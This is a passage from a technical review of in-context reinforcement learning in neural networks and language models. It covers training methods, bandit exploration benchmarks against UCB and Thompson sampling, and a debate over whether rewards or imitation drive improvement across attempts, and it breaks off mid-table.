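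To check that reward scale was the cause, they trained on five video games, multiplying the rewards in one by 100 and dividing those in another by 10. With the ordinary losses, the network learned only the game with the inflated rewards. The new losses were far less affected. The new version also did well on 45 simulated robot skills, such as opening a drawer, where the network isn't told the exact goal. With the same amount of training, it more than doubled the success rate of the original RL². This comparison covers the skills it had trained on, not new ones.

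Better training across many tasks does not necessarily increase learning in context. On BabyAI, a collection of grid tasks with written instructions, an agent had two attempts at each new layout but did better on the second in only a small set of tasks.

### ReLIC: contexts of 64,000 steps

Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) used much longer contexts in *ReLIC*. Their simulated robot has a camera and a sensor that tracks the robot's movement, and it has to find small objects, such as an apple or a bowl, in an unfamiliar house. In each episode, the robot starts in a random place, is given one type of object to find and has up to 500 steps, so a record of many episodes soon contains tens of thousands of images.

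The robot learns by PPO, which uses only fresh experience. If the weights were updated only when a context of 64,000 steps was full, training would need billions of steps. So Elawady and colleagues update them every 256 steps, using everything so far as context but computing the loss only on the newest steps. A final update covers the whole sequence. In an easier version of the task, the robot's success rate rose by 25 percentage points over a series of episodes when it was trained with these partial updates, and by 5 when it was trained without them.

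Their other change deals with irrelevant images. For each past step j, a transformer computes a relevance score xⱼ and gives step i the weight exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ). The weights always add up to 1, so the network has to draw on something even when nothing in the record is useful. ReLIC adds a learned entry with its own score x₀:

weight of step i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₀) + Σ exp(xⱼ)).

When x₀ is high, the network can ignore almost all of the record. With this entry, the robot succeeded 90% of the time in the easier houses after 200 million training steps. Without it or a similar mechanism, the robot succeeded less than 40% of the time.

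Elawady and colleagues trained their model with contexts of about 4,000 steps. In houses it had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 23% in the first episode to 43% after 15. The best alternative, a transformer that could see only the current episode, stayed at about 22%. A model trained for longer at the same context length succeeded more than 55% of the time after 80 episodes, when its record had grown to 32,000 steps. They then trained a separate model on contexts of 64,000 steps, and it kept improving over 175 episodes.

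### Language models trained across episodes

A language model has an advantage over these networks because it already understands instructions and can learn from examples in its prompt. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The model cannot see the map and has to learn it from the record of its own moves.

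The training data came from a conventional agent that had played 250 maps. Rentschler and Roberts put 20 to 40 episodes from the same map into the context in random order, so the model had no trend of improvement to imitate. They then trained a small set of added parameters with deep Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action. Results were similar whether the recorded episodes were mostly successes or mostly failures.

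On 50 new maps of similar size, the model reached the goal about 10% of the time at first, and Rentschler and Roberts report an improvement of roughly 900% over about 30 episodes. Part of that improvement would have occurred even if the model had learned nothing from its context, because the experimenters replaced some of its moves with random ones during the first 20 episodes of each test, starting with nearly all of them and ending with none.

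A different test gives cleaner evidence. After 30 episodes, when the model was choosing every move, the experimenters changed the map without telling it. Its success rate dropped and then recovered almost to the earlier level. The model also improved on maps larger than any in training, but by less.

The random moves were necessary because the model explored poorly without them. It avoided holes but often walked in a loop until it ran out of steps. We would expect this from the two-option example, because the training counted only rewards within the current episode and gave the model no credit for discoveries that would help in later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest rewarding actions for their effect on later episodes.

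Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, did this with a method called LaMer. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection stay in its context. Training credits each action with

(reward still to come in this episode) + γR′ + γ²R″,

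where R′ and R″ are the total rewards in the next two episodes. It also rewards each reflection according to the result of the next attempt. The factor γ controls how much exploration is worth. In the two-option example, trying B first pays off only if γ is above about 0.37. Jiang and colleagues used 0.6.

With the same number of attempts, LaMer had a higher success rate than standard reinforcement learning. The difference was 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on Webshop (a simulated online shop). LaMer also reportedly did better than standard training on harder tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

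On Webshop, a baseline model trained with PPO succeeded on 53.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 54.9% within three, so it gained almost nothing from trying again. Prompting the untrained model to reflect did not help much either. On Sokoban, it solved 12.1% of puzzles within three attempts when prompted to reflect and 12.9% when it tried again without reflecting. LaMer's advantage therefore cannot come from the reflection prompt alone.

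*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Paprika, a method for training a broader skill. It covers ten kinds of text task in which the model has to gather information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, murder mysteries and a bandit problem. Most of these tasks have no known good algorithm to imitate, so the researchers had a language model attempt each task many times, using settings that encouraged variety. They then paired its best attempt with a randomly chosen worse one and trained the model to make the better attempt more likely.

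Generating the attempts was the main cost, so they directed the effort towards tasks with the most to teach, measured by

ν = standard deviation of the score / average score.

If a task gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, ν is 0.33 when the model succeeds nine times in ten, 1 when it succeeds half the time and 3 when it succeeds once in ten. The measure therefore favours tasks that the model can solve but usually doesn't. Since ν is unknown before the model has tried a task, Tajwar and colleagues assume that similar tasks are about equally useful for training. They treat groups of similar tasks as the options of a bandit and choose among them with UCB.

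After training on some kinds of task, Paprika's model also improved on kinds it had not been trained on. Unlike LaMer's model, it learns from the answers and hints it receives during a task, because each task lasts one episode and the score arrives only at the end. The results are therefore evidence that strategies for gathering information can transfer to new kinds of task, but not that a model learns from numerical rewards across attempts.

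### Does the ability emerge?

Moeini and colleagues argue that a network trained by reward arrives on its own at a learning algorithm as a good solution, and that in this sense the ability "truly emerges". For such networks, they reject the 2024 bandit study's objection that developers explicitly train purpose-built models to learn in context.

RL² had no recordings of a better learner to copy, yet it earned 156.2 on random MDPs with ten episodes each, while the best hand-designed algorithm in the comparison earned 150.2. ReLIC's ability to learn in context appeared late in training. Models trained for 52 or 157 million steps did no better with more experience in a house. Between 262 and 367 million steps, success in the first episode rose by only 2 percentage points, but success after 15 episodes rose by 10. AdA and ReLIC could also use expert demonstrations in their context, although neither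 had trained on any.

Developers hide the goal from the network, let its memory persist between episodes and usually add up the rewards across them. To maximise this total, the network has to learn from its context, by whatever method it finds. The ability depends closely on these choices. Llama did not learn to explore when its training ignored later episodes, and AdA stopped improving soon after passing the number of attempts it had practised. Elawady and colleagues warn that a network has no incentive to use its context if it can memorise the training tasks instead.

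The objection is strongest against methods such as Algorithm Distillation, whose training data shows the learning process itself. It is weaker against the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which also learns by imitation but explores even though its labels contain no exploration to copy, so the dispute is not simply between imitation and reward.

The dispute about emergence matters little to the bandit study's question of whether ordinary language models can learn from rewards without special training, because training by reward across episodes is itself special training. The performance of LaMer's base model before such training is more relevant. Reflecting on its failures helped it no more than trying again. This was a small model tested on a few tasks, but whatever ability it later showed to learn across attempts came largely from the training.

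## How well do language models explore from a record of past rewards?

LaMer's games required planning as well as exploration, while a bandit tests only exploration. In the bandit test, an ordinary language model reads a description of the options and a record of its own choices and payoffs, then chooses again. UCB and Thompson sampling can use the same record, so they are clear baselines.

### The first tests

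Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, set the pattern for these tests in 2024. Their harder task has five buttons. One pays 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.4. The easier task has four buttons and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Five either-or choices about the prompt produced 32 versions:

- the options are buttons to press or advertisements to show
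- the prompt does or does not hint that the model should balance exploration and exploitation
- the record is a raw list of rounds or a table with the number of tries and average payoff of each option
- the model names one option or gives a probability for each
- the model answers at once or reasons step by step first

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played mostly for 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs per version. Total reward could not separate good methods from bad ones with so few short runs, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured two kinds of failure directly. In a "suffix failure", the model never chooses the best option in the second half of the run. In a "uniform-like failure", it keeps spreading its choices over all the options. The measure for the second is K × m, where K is the number of options and m is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen one. It equals 1 when the choices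 are even. If the least-chosen of five options gets 8 rounds out of 100, it equals 5 × 0.08 = 0.4.

The results below are for the harder task after 100 rounds. Rewards are scaled so that the expected result is 0 for always choosing a worse button and 1 for always choosing the best.

| Method | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness (K × m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
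| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 with hint, table and reinforced reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt (a raw list, no hint and no reasoning), GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB even though half of its runs failed. In the other runs, it found the best button early by chance and kept pressing it, which earns more over 100 rounds than UCB's continued testing. But a model that has abandoned the best button does not return to it, like the greedy rule. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of the runs failed in this way, and the average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

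Only one version avoided both failures. It combined GPT-4 with the hint, the summary table, an instruction to reason and a reminder to reason at the end of the prompt. Without that reminder, three runs in ten failed. In a longer test, with 40 runs of 200 rounds, 3% of the successful version's runs were suffix failures, about the same as for UCB. The figure rose to 12% when a raw list replaced the table. The successful version explored adequately, but its median reward was 0.54, compared with 0.59 for Thompson sampling and 0.70 for UCB.

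Krishnamurthy and colleagues doubted that the table would help in more complicated tasks, where an agent may see each situation only once or twice and so has little to average. They found that most versions of GPT-4 did well on the easier task by acting almost greedily. When payoffs differ widely, an agent can usually find the best option in a few tries, so good results on such tasks are weak evidence of exploration.

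### Greed, copying and correct reasoning that goes unused

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to 16 bandits with 5 or 20 options and up to 1,000 rounds. UCB chose the best option in 33% of the first 100 rounds and in 65% of all 1,000. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a summary table, chose it in 9% and 11%. It also neglected some options from the start, and after 100 rounds its evenness score was 0.10, compared with 0.82 for UCB. More experience hardly improved its choices because it kept trying the same few options.

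In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and found that the main cause of poor exploration was greed. With ten options and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried 6.5 options on average and the smallest tried four. The models tried almost no new options after the tenth round. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the options. Their regret stayed higher than UCB's, except with 20 options, where the larger models finished with lower regret. Schmied and colleagues attribute that exception to the test being short, since UCB spends the first 20 of its 50 rounds trying each option once.

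Small models also copied the option that appeared most often in the record. Schmied and colleagues separated this from greediness by writing artificial records in which one option appeared up to 100 times in a row, regardless of its reward. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent option 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it remained greedy. Schmied and colleagues suspect that copying is left over from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue the pattern in its input.

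The third problem was that the largest model often didn't act on its own reasoning. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each option's score and act on the result. The model calculated the right option 87% of the time, but in those cases it chose that option only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it chose the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried. These two choices can differ only when UCB calls for an untried option, so the model mostly departed from its own calculation when it should have explored.

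### Doing the arithmetic for the model

With a summary table, the model doesn't have to count or average rewards. Nie and colleagues went further and gave the model both terms of the UCB formula for every option, so it only had to add them and pick the option with the largest total. They scored each method by its win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward.

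Gemini 1.5 Pro won 45.5% of its comparisons when given a raw list, 60.0% when given a summary table and 59.6% when given the UCB terms. UCB itself won 90.6%. Gemma models with 9 billion parameters did worse with the table or the UCB terms than with the raw list. A win rate depends on which rivals are compared and doesn't measure the size of each win, but even with these limits, the gap between Gemini and UCB is large.

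The UCB terms were much more useful in a film-recommendation task built from real users' ratings. This task is a contextual bandit, in which the best option depends on information that changes each round, here the user's profile. A plain average for each film would hide differences between users. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 7.1% of its comparisons with a raw list and 64.3% with terms from LinUCB, the version of UCB for such tasks. LinUCB itself won 96.4%.

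In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly passes arithmetic questions to one of two helpers. It sees how often each has been right, so it doesn't have to add up the rewards itself. In one test, the helpers answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In half of its runs, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, still relied mainly on the worse helper in the last ten rounds, even with a reminder that a rarely tried helper might deserve more chances.

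With the UCB formula in its prompt, this happened in 23% of runs, and cumulative regret fell from 20.0 to 13.5. When a separate calculator supplied the finished scores, it never happened, and regret was 9.9, almost the same as UCB's 9.8. But choosing the larger of two finished scores takes no judgement about exploration, so that result is due to the calculator. The test with the formula is more informative because it shows that the model could not reliably apply the rule even when it was given it.

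### Forcing the model to try more options

A simpler remedy is to make the model try every action once. When Schmied and colleagues did this, the largest Gemma 2 model performed nearly as well as UCB. The model could therefore use a record that covered every action fairly well, and its main weakness was collecting one.

Another remedy is to make the model's choices more random by raising its temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested several temperatures with Llama 3.1 8B on a 500-round bandit. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the model chose the best option only 10% of the time and had a regret of 90.0. Even the greedy rule, which normally tries every option once before it settles, had a regret of 48.5. Thompson sampling had a regret of 25.7, and UCB had 17.6.

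A temperature of 1.5 reduced the model's regret to 34.6 and eliminated suffix failures, but it also led to more invalid answers. Exploration requires trying different actions, but temperature randomises words, so differently worded answers may name the same option, and an unlikely word may make an answer unusable.

DORA Explorer randomises whole actions instead. The model lists several candidates, and each one gets a score

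s = α × mean − (1 − α) × variance,

where the mean and variance are those of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate's tokens, rescaled to make candidates comparable, and α sets the balance between them. The method then picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λs). In the bandit test, λ rises from 0 to 40 over the run. At 0, all candidates are equally likely. At 40, a candidate that scores just 0.1 higher than another is exp(4), or about 55, times as likely.

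This reduced regret to 28.7, close to Thompson sampling, with no suffix failures in 20 runs. But raising the temperature alone gave much of the improvement over the default settings. The exploration also comes from the schedule, since a score based on token probabilities does not measure the model's uncertainty about an option.

In text adventures, where nobody knows in advance when exploration will help, the model itself decides when and how strongly to explore. The method also discards actions that the model has already tried in response to the same observation, which helps it escape loops. On a set of cooking games, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.5% with this method, compared with 31.4% with a standard reasoning prompt. These games have no UCB or Thompson sampling baseline.

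### Training the model to explore

Nie and colleagues ran UCB on many bandits and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's choices from the record, much as Algorithm Distillation does with a network trained from scratch. The model's win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, higher than any untrained version of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro but still well below UCB's 90.6%. In the film task, training on records that included the LinUCB terms raised its win rate to 89.3%, not far from LinUCB's 96.4%. Training only on easy bandits with five options also helped on hard ones with 20 options, where the trained model won 48.4% of its comparisons and the untrained model won 34.0% with a summary table.

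Putting examples of UCB's play in the prompt helped less reliably. Five sample runs raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's win rate to 50.2% when they included processed statistics, but did not raise it when they were raw lists. They lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate in both formats. Nie and colleagues suspect that their handwritten examples disrupted the larger model's reasoning.

Schmied and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 2 model matched UCB's regret after training on 32,000 runs of UCB play. They also trained models by reward, letting them write out their reasoning before each choice, which lowered regret. When the record contained only a few repetitions, the smallest model copied the repeated option in 35% of its choices, down from 70% before this training. The share of options it tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level, but it still explored less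 than UCB. Adding a bonus of 1 for choosing an untried option during training raised the share from 50% to 70% and brought regret closer to UCB's.

A method can earn a good average reward even if a minority of its runs settle permanently on a poor option, as in the 2024 tests. This can also happen after training. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares imitation of expert play with several kinds of reward training. The trained models performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, including in runs six times longer than those in training. But they were more likely than models without this training to stop exploring early and fail badly. Models trained to imitate UCB earned more than UCB by becoming greedier.

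Reward training on ordinary tasks may reduce exploration further. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives models 100 steps in each of three environments, asks them only to gather useful information, and measures how much they discover. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% on average before training for task success and 18.8% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%. The test measures thorough searching without payoffs, so a high score does not establish that a model can weigh a small, noisy difference between two options.

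Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, trained language models to imitate optimal play in tasks with changing states, some of them partly hidden. This roughly halved a model's shortfall from the best possible reward in long, fully visible tasks. But the prompt at test time also contained examples of optimal play, so the model did not have to discover good actions. They compared the trained model only with random play and the untrained model, not with UCB or Thompson sampling.

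### Learning labels from right-or-wrong feedback

Classification becomes a contextual bandit when the model learns only whether its chosen label was right. In each round, it reads a new text, such as a customer's question, and picks a label from a fixed list. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* with models of about 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that models can learn the task from feedback on their own guesses, and that larger models tend to learn it better.

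The naive version of in-context reinforcement learning adds every text, guess and reward to the context. It is unstable because the model does not explore enough and its early guesses influence later ones. Keeping only the rounds with correct guesses makes learning more reliable, as does including a new random sample of past rounds each time, which varies the model's guesses.

Discarding the failures works because the models make poor use of them, partly because a failure contains less information than a success. With 50 labels, a correct guess identifies the right label for that text, while a wrong guess rules out only one. A good learner would still use the failures. UCB and Thompson sampling both count them against an option, and without them neither could tell an option that usually works from one that rarely does. Once only correct guesses remain, the context looks like an ordinary set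 of worked examples, except that the model has found the answers by trial and error.

### The importance of names

The labels in such tasks usually mean something, and models can learn more slowly when the labels are meaningless. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured how much labels can also mislead models. Its bandit had three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison, each option gave the same reward every time, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. Regret ranged from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst, and UCB1 scored 0.15.

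When the options' names were random strings of characters, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 or 0.16, matching UCB1, while OLMo 3.1 32B had between 0.29 and 0.47. Austin and colleagues then named the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest". Qwen3's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's reached 1.00 in one scenario, meaning it chose the worst option in every round. These names had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the options had misleading descriptions of clothes instead. UCB1 does not use the names, so they cannot affect it.

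The models also explored much more, and relied less on the names, when the payoffs were negative (−25, −50 and −75). Subtracting a constant from every payoff keeps the differences between the options the same and does not change UCB1's choices. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned from ordinary text to expect positive rewards, so they stop searching when a payoff is positive and try something else when it is negative.

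### Newer models and longer reasoning

Models released after 2024 still tend to commit early to one option. Choi and colleagues also ran their helper task with GPT-4 and GPT-5, giving one helper a success rate of 0.6 and the other 0.5. The prompt contained a summary of the record, a hint about untested options and an instruction to reason carefully, much like the one prompt that had worked for Krishnamurthy and colleagues. But over 30 runs of 50 rounds, both models and Qwen2.5-7B tended to give nearly all the questions to one helper, and in many runs it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others but was still far from UCB's pattern.

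A difference of 0.1 between the helpers' success rates is hard to detect in 50 rounds. Even with 25 questions per helper, the measured difference would typically be off by about 0.14 by chance, so choosing the worse helper is often just bad luck. A clearer sign of poor exploration is that the models stopped testing the alternative so early, while UCB kept using both helpers.

Longer reasoning helps language models most after they have collected the evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) studied how players collect evidence separately from how they use it. A player has 2 to 15 chances to press one of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. At the end, the player must name the unusual button. Some buttons are temporarily unavailable in some rounds. Presses earn nothing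 by themselves, so this is not a standard bandit, and the researchers compare players with an optimal player instead of UCB or Thompson sampling.

The optimal player succeeds 67.8% of the time. The human participants averaged about 61%, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as they did. To separate skill at collecting evidence from skill at drawing conclusions, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have succeeded by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence it had collected. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced those from poor choices of evidence by only 3.0. Several models matched or surpassed people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to press, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the tested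 configurations.

The best strategy in this task is to keep pressing the available button that currently looks most likely to be the unusual one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. This resembles the uniform-like failures of 2024 more than greedy choices, because in those failures too, the model did not use its record to decide what to test next.

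In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on a task closer to real use. The models chose batches of experiments from seven existing datasets on subjects such as proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. The study compared them with statistical methods that predict the value of each untested candidate and the uncertainty of that prediction, then choose by a rule such as UCB, Thompson sampling or greedy selection. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets but did not reliably beat the statistical baseline across all seven.

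The models explored less than their reasoning implied. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to rarer or more novel choices. They stayed closer to candidates already in the record than all but one of the statistical methods, the exception being a method that changes a single component of the best candidate so far. The language models avoided the uncertain candidates that UCB favored. Longer reasoning made their choices cluster even more tightly.

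Akke and colleagues argue that this differs from the earlier gap between reasoning and action. The models did act on their plans to explore, but the "new" options they tried were usually slight variations on something in the context. A tool that reported statistical uncertainty helped only partly, making their choices about as novel as those of a greedy method. The models explored again when the record of past experiments was removed from the context. But they need that record to learn, so Akke and colleagues recommend separating a model's prior knowledge from the incoming data instead of relying on one prompt to handle both.

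## Do language models improve because of the rewards in the prompt?

In a bandit, the rewards are the only evidence about which option is best. A program or story that a language model wrote earlier may also contain a good idea, a visible mistake or even the right answer, so the next attempt could improve on it regardless of its score. Two studies that put raw attempts and their scores into a prompt disagree about why later attempts improve. Song and colleagues conclude that language models carry out reinforcement learning in context, while Kwon and colleagues, in an October 2026 paper, conclude that the models mostly imitate the attempts in the prompt.

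### ICRL prompting

Song and colleagues call their method ICRL prompting. In each round, the prompt contains the task description, as many earlier attempts and rewards as will fit, and a short instruction. The model makes a new attempt, a scorer gives it a number labelled "Reward", and both join the record for the next round. The model gets no other feedback. An exploration instruction asks for a response completely different from all the earlier ones, and an exploitation instruction asks the model to use the earlier responses to get a higher reward. The preset version alternates between the two instructions. In the autonomous version, the model chooses between them each round.

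One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. It also graded each of its own steps, giving 3 if 24 was surely still reachable, 1 if it was likely reachable and 0 if it was impossible to reach. In one example, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, and adds 4 to get 10. The first two steps earn 3 each and the last earns 0. A model that learns from rewards should keep the first two steps and change the third, since 4 × 6 = 24.

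In another test, GPT-4.1 mini played 30 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The agent types short commands and earns up to 100 points for completing subgoals. The table compares ICRL prompting with three alternatives. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own work, and Reflexion has it write a reflection after each attempt.

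| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average score |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL prompting, preset | 90% | 88 |
| ICRL prompting, autonomous | 84% | 87 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

Both columns give the best result so far, so a Game of 24 problem counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts succeeded. This measure favours methods that produce varied attempts. Independent samples can repeat the same failed idea many times, while ICRL prompting shows the model its failures and regularly asks for something different. That could help even without rewards. In ScienceWorld, the record also includes the simulator's replies, so a model can see that a command was invalid and avoid it next time without using the score.

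The creative writing test is less open to this objection, because ICRL prompting was judged on its 50th attempt, while Reflexion and best-of-N were judged on their highest-scoring one. The task was to write four coherent paragraphs that each end with a given sentence, and GPT-4.1 scored each passage for coherence. In a separate automated comparison of the final texts, ICRL prompting beat Reflexion 59% of the time, Self-Refine 86% and best-of-N 94%. When Song and colleagues ran 50 more rounds, coherence scores kept rising with ICRL prompting but levelled off and then declined with Self-Refine.

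Results on competition mathematics were more mixed. Song and colleagues used two American contests for school students, AIME and HMMT, and a separate model scored each answer with the help of the known solution. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | Contest | ICRL prompting | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 33.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 46.7 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
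| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | HMMT | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | AIME | 80.0 | 83.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 20.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 35.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Phi-4 | HMMT | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4 | AIME | 40.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 |

ICRL prompting has the highest score in four of the eight rows, ties for it in three and loses in one. Almost all the scores are multiples of 3.33, as they would be on a set of 30 problems, so the loss amounts to a single problem. The lead over Self-Refine on AIME with ordinary Qwen3-32B is also one problem, and it disappears when the context is 16,000 tokens instead of 32,000, where both methods score 43.3%. In creative writing with Phi-4, Self-Refine outscored ICRL prompting by 52 to 50.

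### The evidence that rewards are responsible

Song and colleagues call their argument a "duck test": if the process behaves like reinforcement learning in every respect, it probably is reinforcement learning. Their evidence is that scores rise over time, the model alternates between exploring and exploiting, and performance drops when the record of past attempts is short or the reward is missing. Only the test without rewards bears directly on whether rewards cause the improvement. A model that merely got better by rereading its attempts would also improve over time and do worse with a short record, and in the preset version the instructions themselves produce the alternation.

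For that test, Song and colleagues set every reward to 0, and performance fell. But in the Game of 24, a 0 means that the target is out of reach, so setting every reward to 0 falsely marks good steps as dead ends, which deleting the rewards would not do. Kwon and colleagues compared zero rewards with no rewards on programming tasks. When the prompt showed ten earlier programs without rewards, about 34% of new programs matched one of them, compared with about 27% when every earlier program had a reward of 0. Some of the drop that Song and colleagues saw may therefore come from false information rather than a lack of information.

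Another of their controls gave the model its past attempts and the exploration instruction but no rewards. The model did significantly worse than with the full method, so variety alone does not explain the gains. But this control also removed the exploitation instruction, which tells the model to build on good attempts, and either change could have caused the drop. When Song and colleagues kept the rewards and always used the exploitation instruction, the model did about as well as with the full method. They did not compare this with the same instruction without rewards.

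Their best evidence comes from a task in which the model could not know the answer. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. Information about the real abstracts could reach the model only through this score. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. ICRL prompting reached 0.59 after 200 rounds and was still improving.

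The model could also have raised that score just by writing longer abstracts, since recall doesn't penalise extra words and longer abstracts tend to cover more of a field's usual vocabulary. If it discovered this from the rewards, it learned from them to write at length, but not what the papers contained. If its drafts grew longer only because each had to differ from the last, the rewards may have played no part. A run with the same scores attached to the wrong drafts would have distinguished these possibilities.

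Song and colleagues also tested whether rewards affect attention inside Qwen3-32B. They took five attempts at each of 100 writing tasks, randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10, and measured how much attention the model paid to each attempt. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which separately weights the parts of the input. Of the 2,048 heads they tested, 597 responded to the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of those 597, 249 paid more attention to attempts with high rewards and 348 to those with low rewards.

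Because the labels were random, the differences in attention must come from the labels, not the quality of the text. But with 500 observations per head, a correlation of only 0.09 is statistically significant, even though it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a head's attention. The experiment is good evidence that the model reads the rewards, which Kwon and colleagues also accept, but not that the rewards improve its answers, because it did not test whether the labels changed the next passage.

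In two of the tests, GPT-4.1 supplied both the answers and the rewards. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in such systems as "(apparent)" and recommends a separate model for the environment, so that the agent does not accidentally benefit from information held by the environment. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 does an extra calculation to produce each grade. Part of the gain may therefore come from more computation on the same problem, which a written comment could also have supplied.

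### Changing the rewards and keeping the attempts

Kwon and colleagues ran the comparison that the zero-reward test leaves out. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The model worked through 10 rounds on ScienceWorld and 50 on the programming tasks, with up to 10 past attempts in the prompt. The attempts appeared with one of four kinds of reward:

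- the true reward (for a program, the share of tests it passed)
- a flipped reward, so that a program that passed 80% of its tests appeared with 20%
- a random reward, drawn from the rewards that occurred in the task
- no reward at all

With true rewards, the model clearly outperformed independent attempts on all three benchmarks. It did about equally well with random rewards or none. Flipped rewards slightly lowered its scores on the programming tasks, but the scores stayed well above those of independent attempts. On ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B's scores also didn't clearly differ between true, random and flipped rewards.

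In these runs the record grows, so a different reward in one round can lead to different attempts in the next. To avoid this, Kwon and colleagues also fixed the record at five independent attempts and changed only the rewards beside them. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-task pairs. They called an improvement reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than with no past attempts, random rewards or flipped rewards. Only 14 pairs met this standard. In another 133, the model did better than it did with no past attempts, but true rewards did not beat both random and flipped rewards. The other 213 showed no improvement.

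Stronger models improved more often, but not because they made more use of the reward. GPT-5 mini improved on 23 of the 30 HumanEval+ tasks and Llama-3.1-8B on three, but each model had only one reward-sensitive task.

### Copying past attempts

If the rewards aren't responsible, something else in the attempts must be. Kwon and colleagues proposed imitation and tested it by measuring how much the presence of an attempt in the prompt raises the chance that Qwen-3.5-9B will produce it again. For an attempt τ, they calculated

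Δ = log π(τ | prompt with τ) − log π(τ | prompt without τ),

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. They used ten past programs for each task and did this for the one with the lowest reward and the one with the highest.

| Reward shown with the attempt | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Worst attempt copied | Best attempt copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
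| True | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Flipped for this attempt only | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

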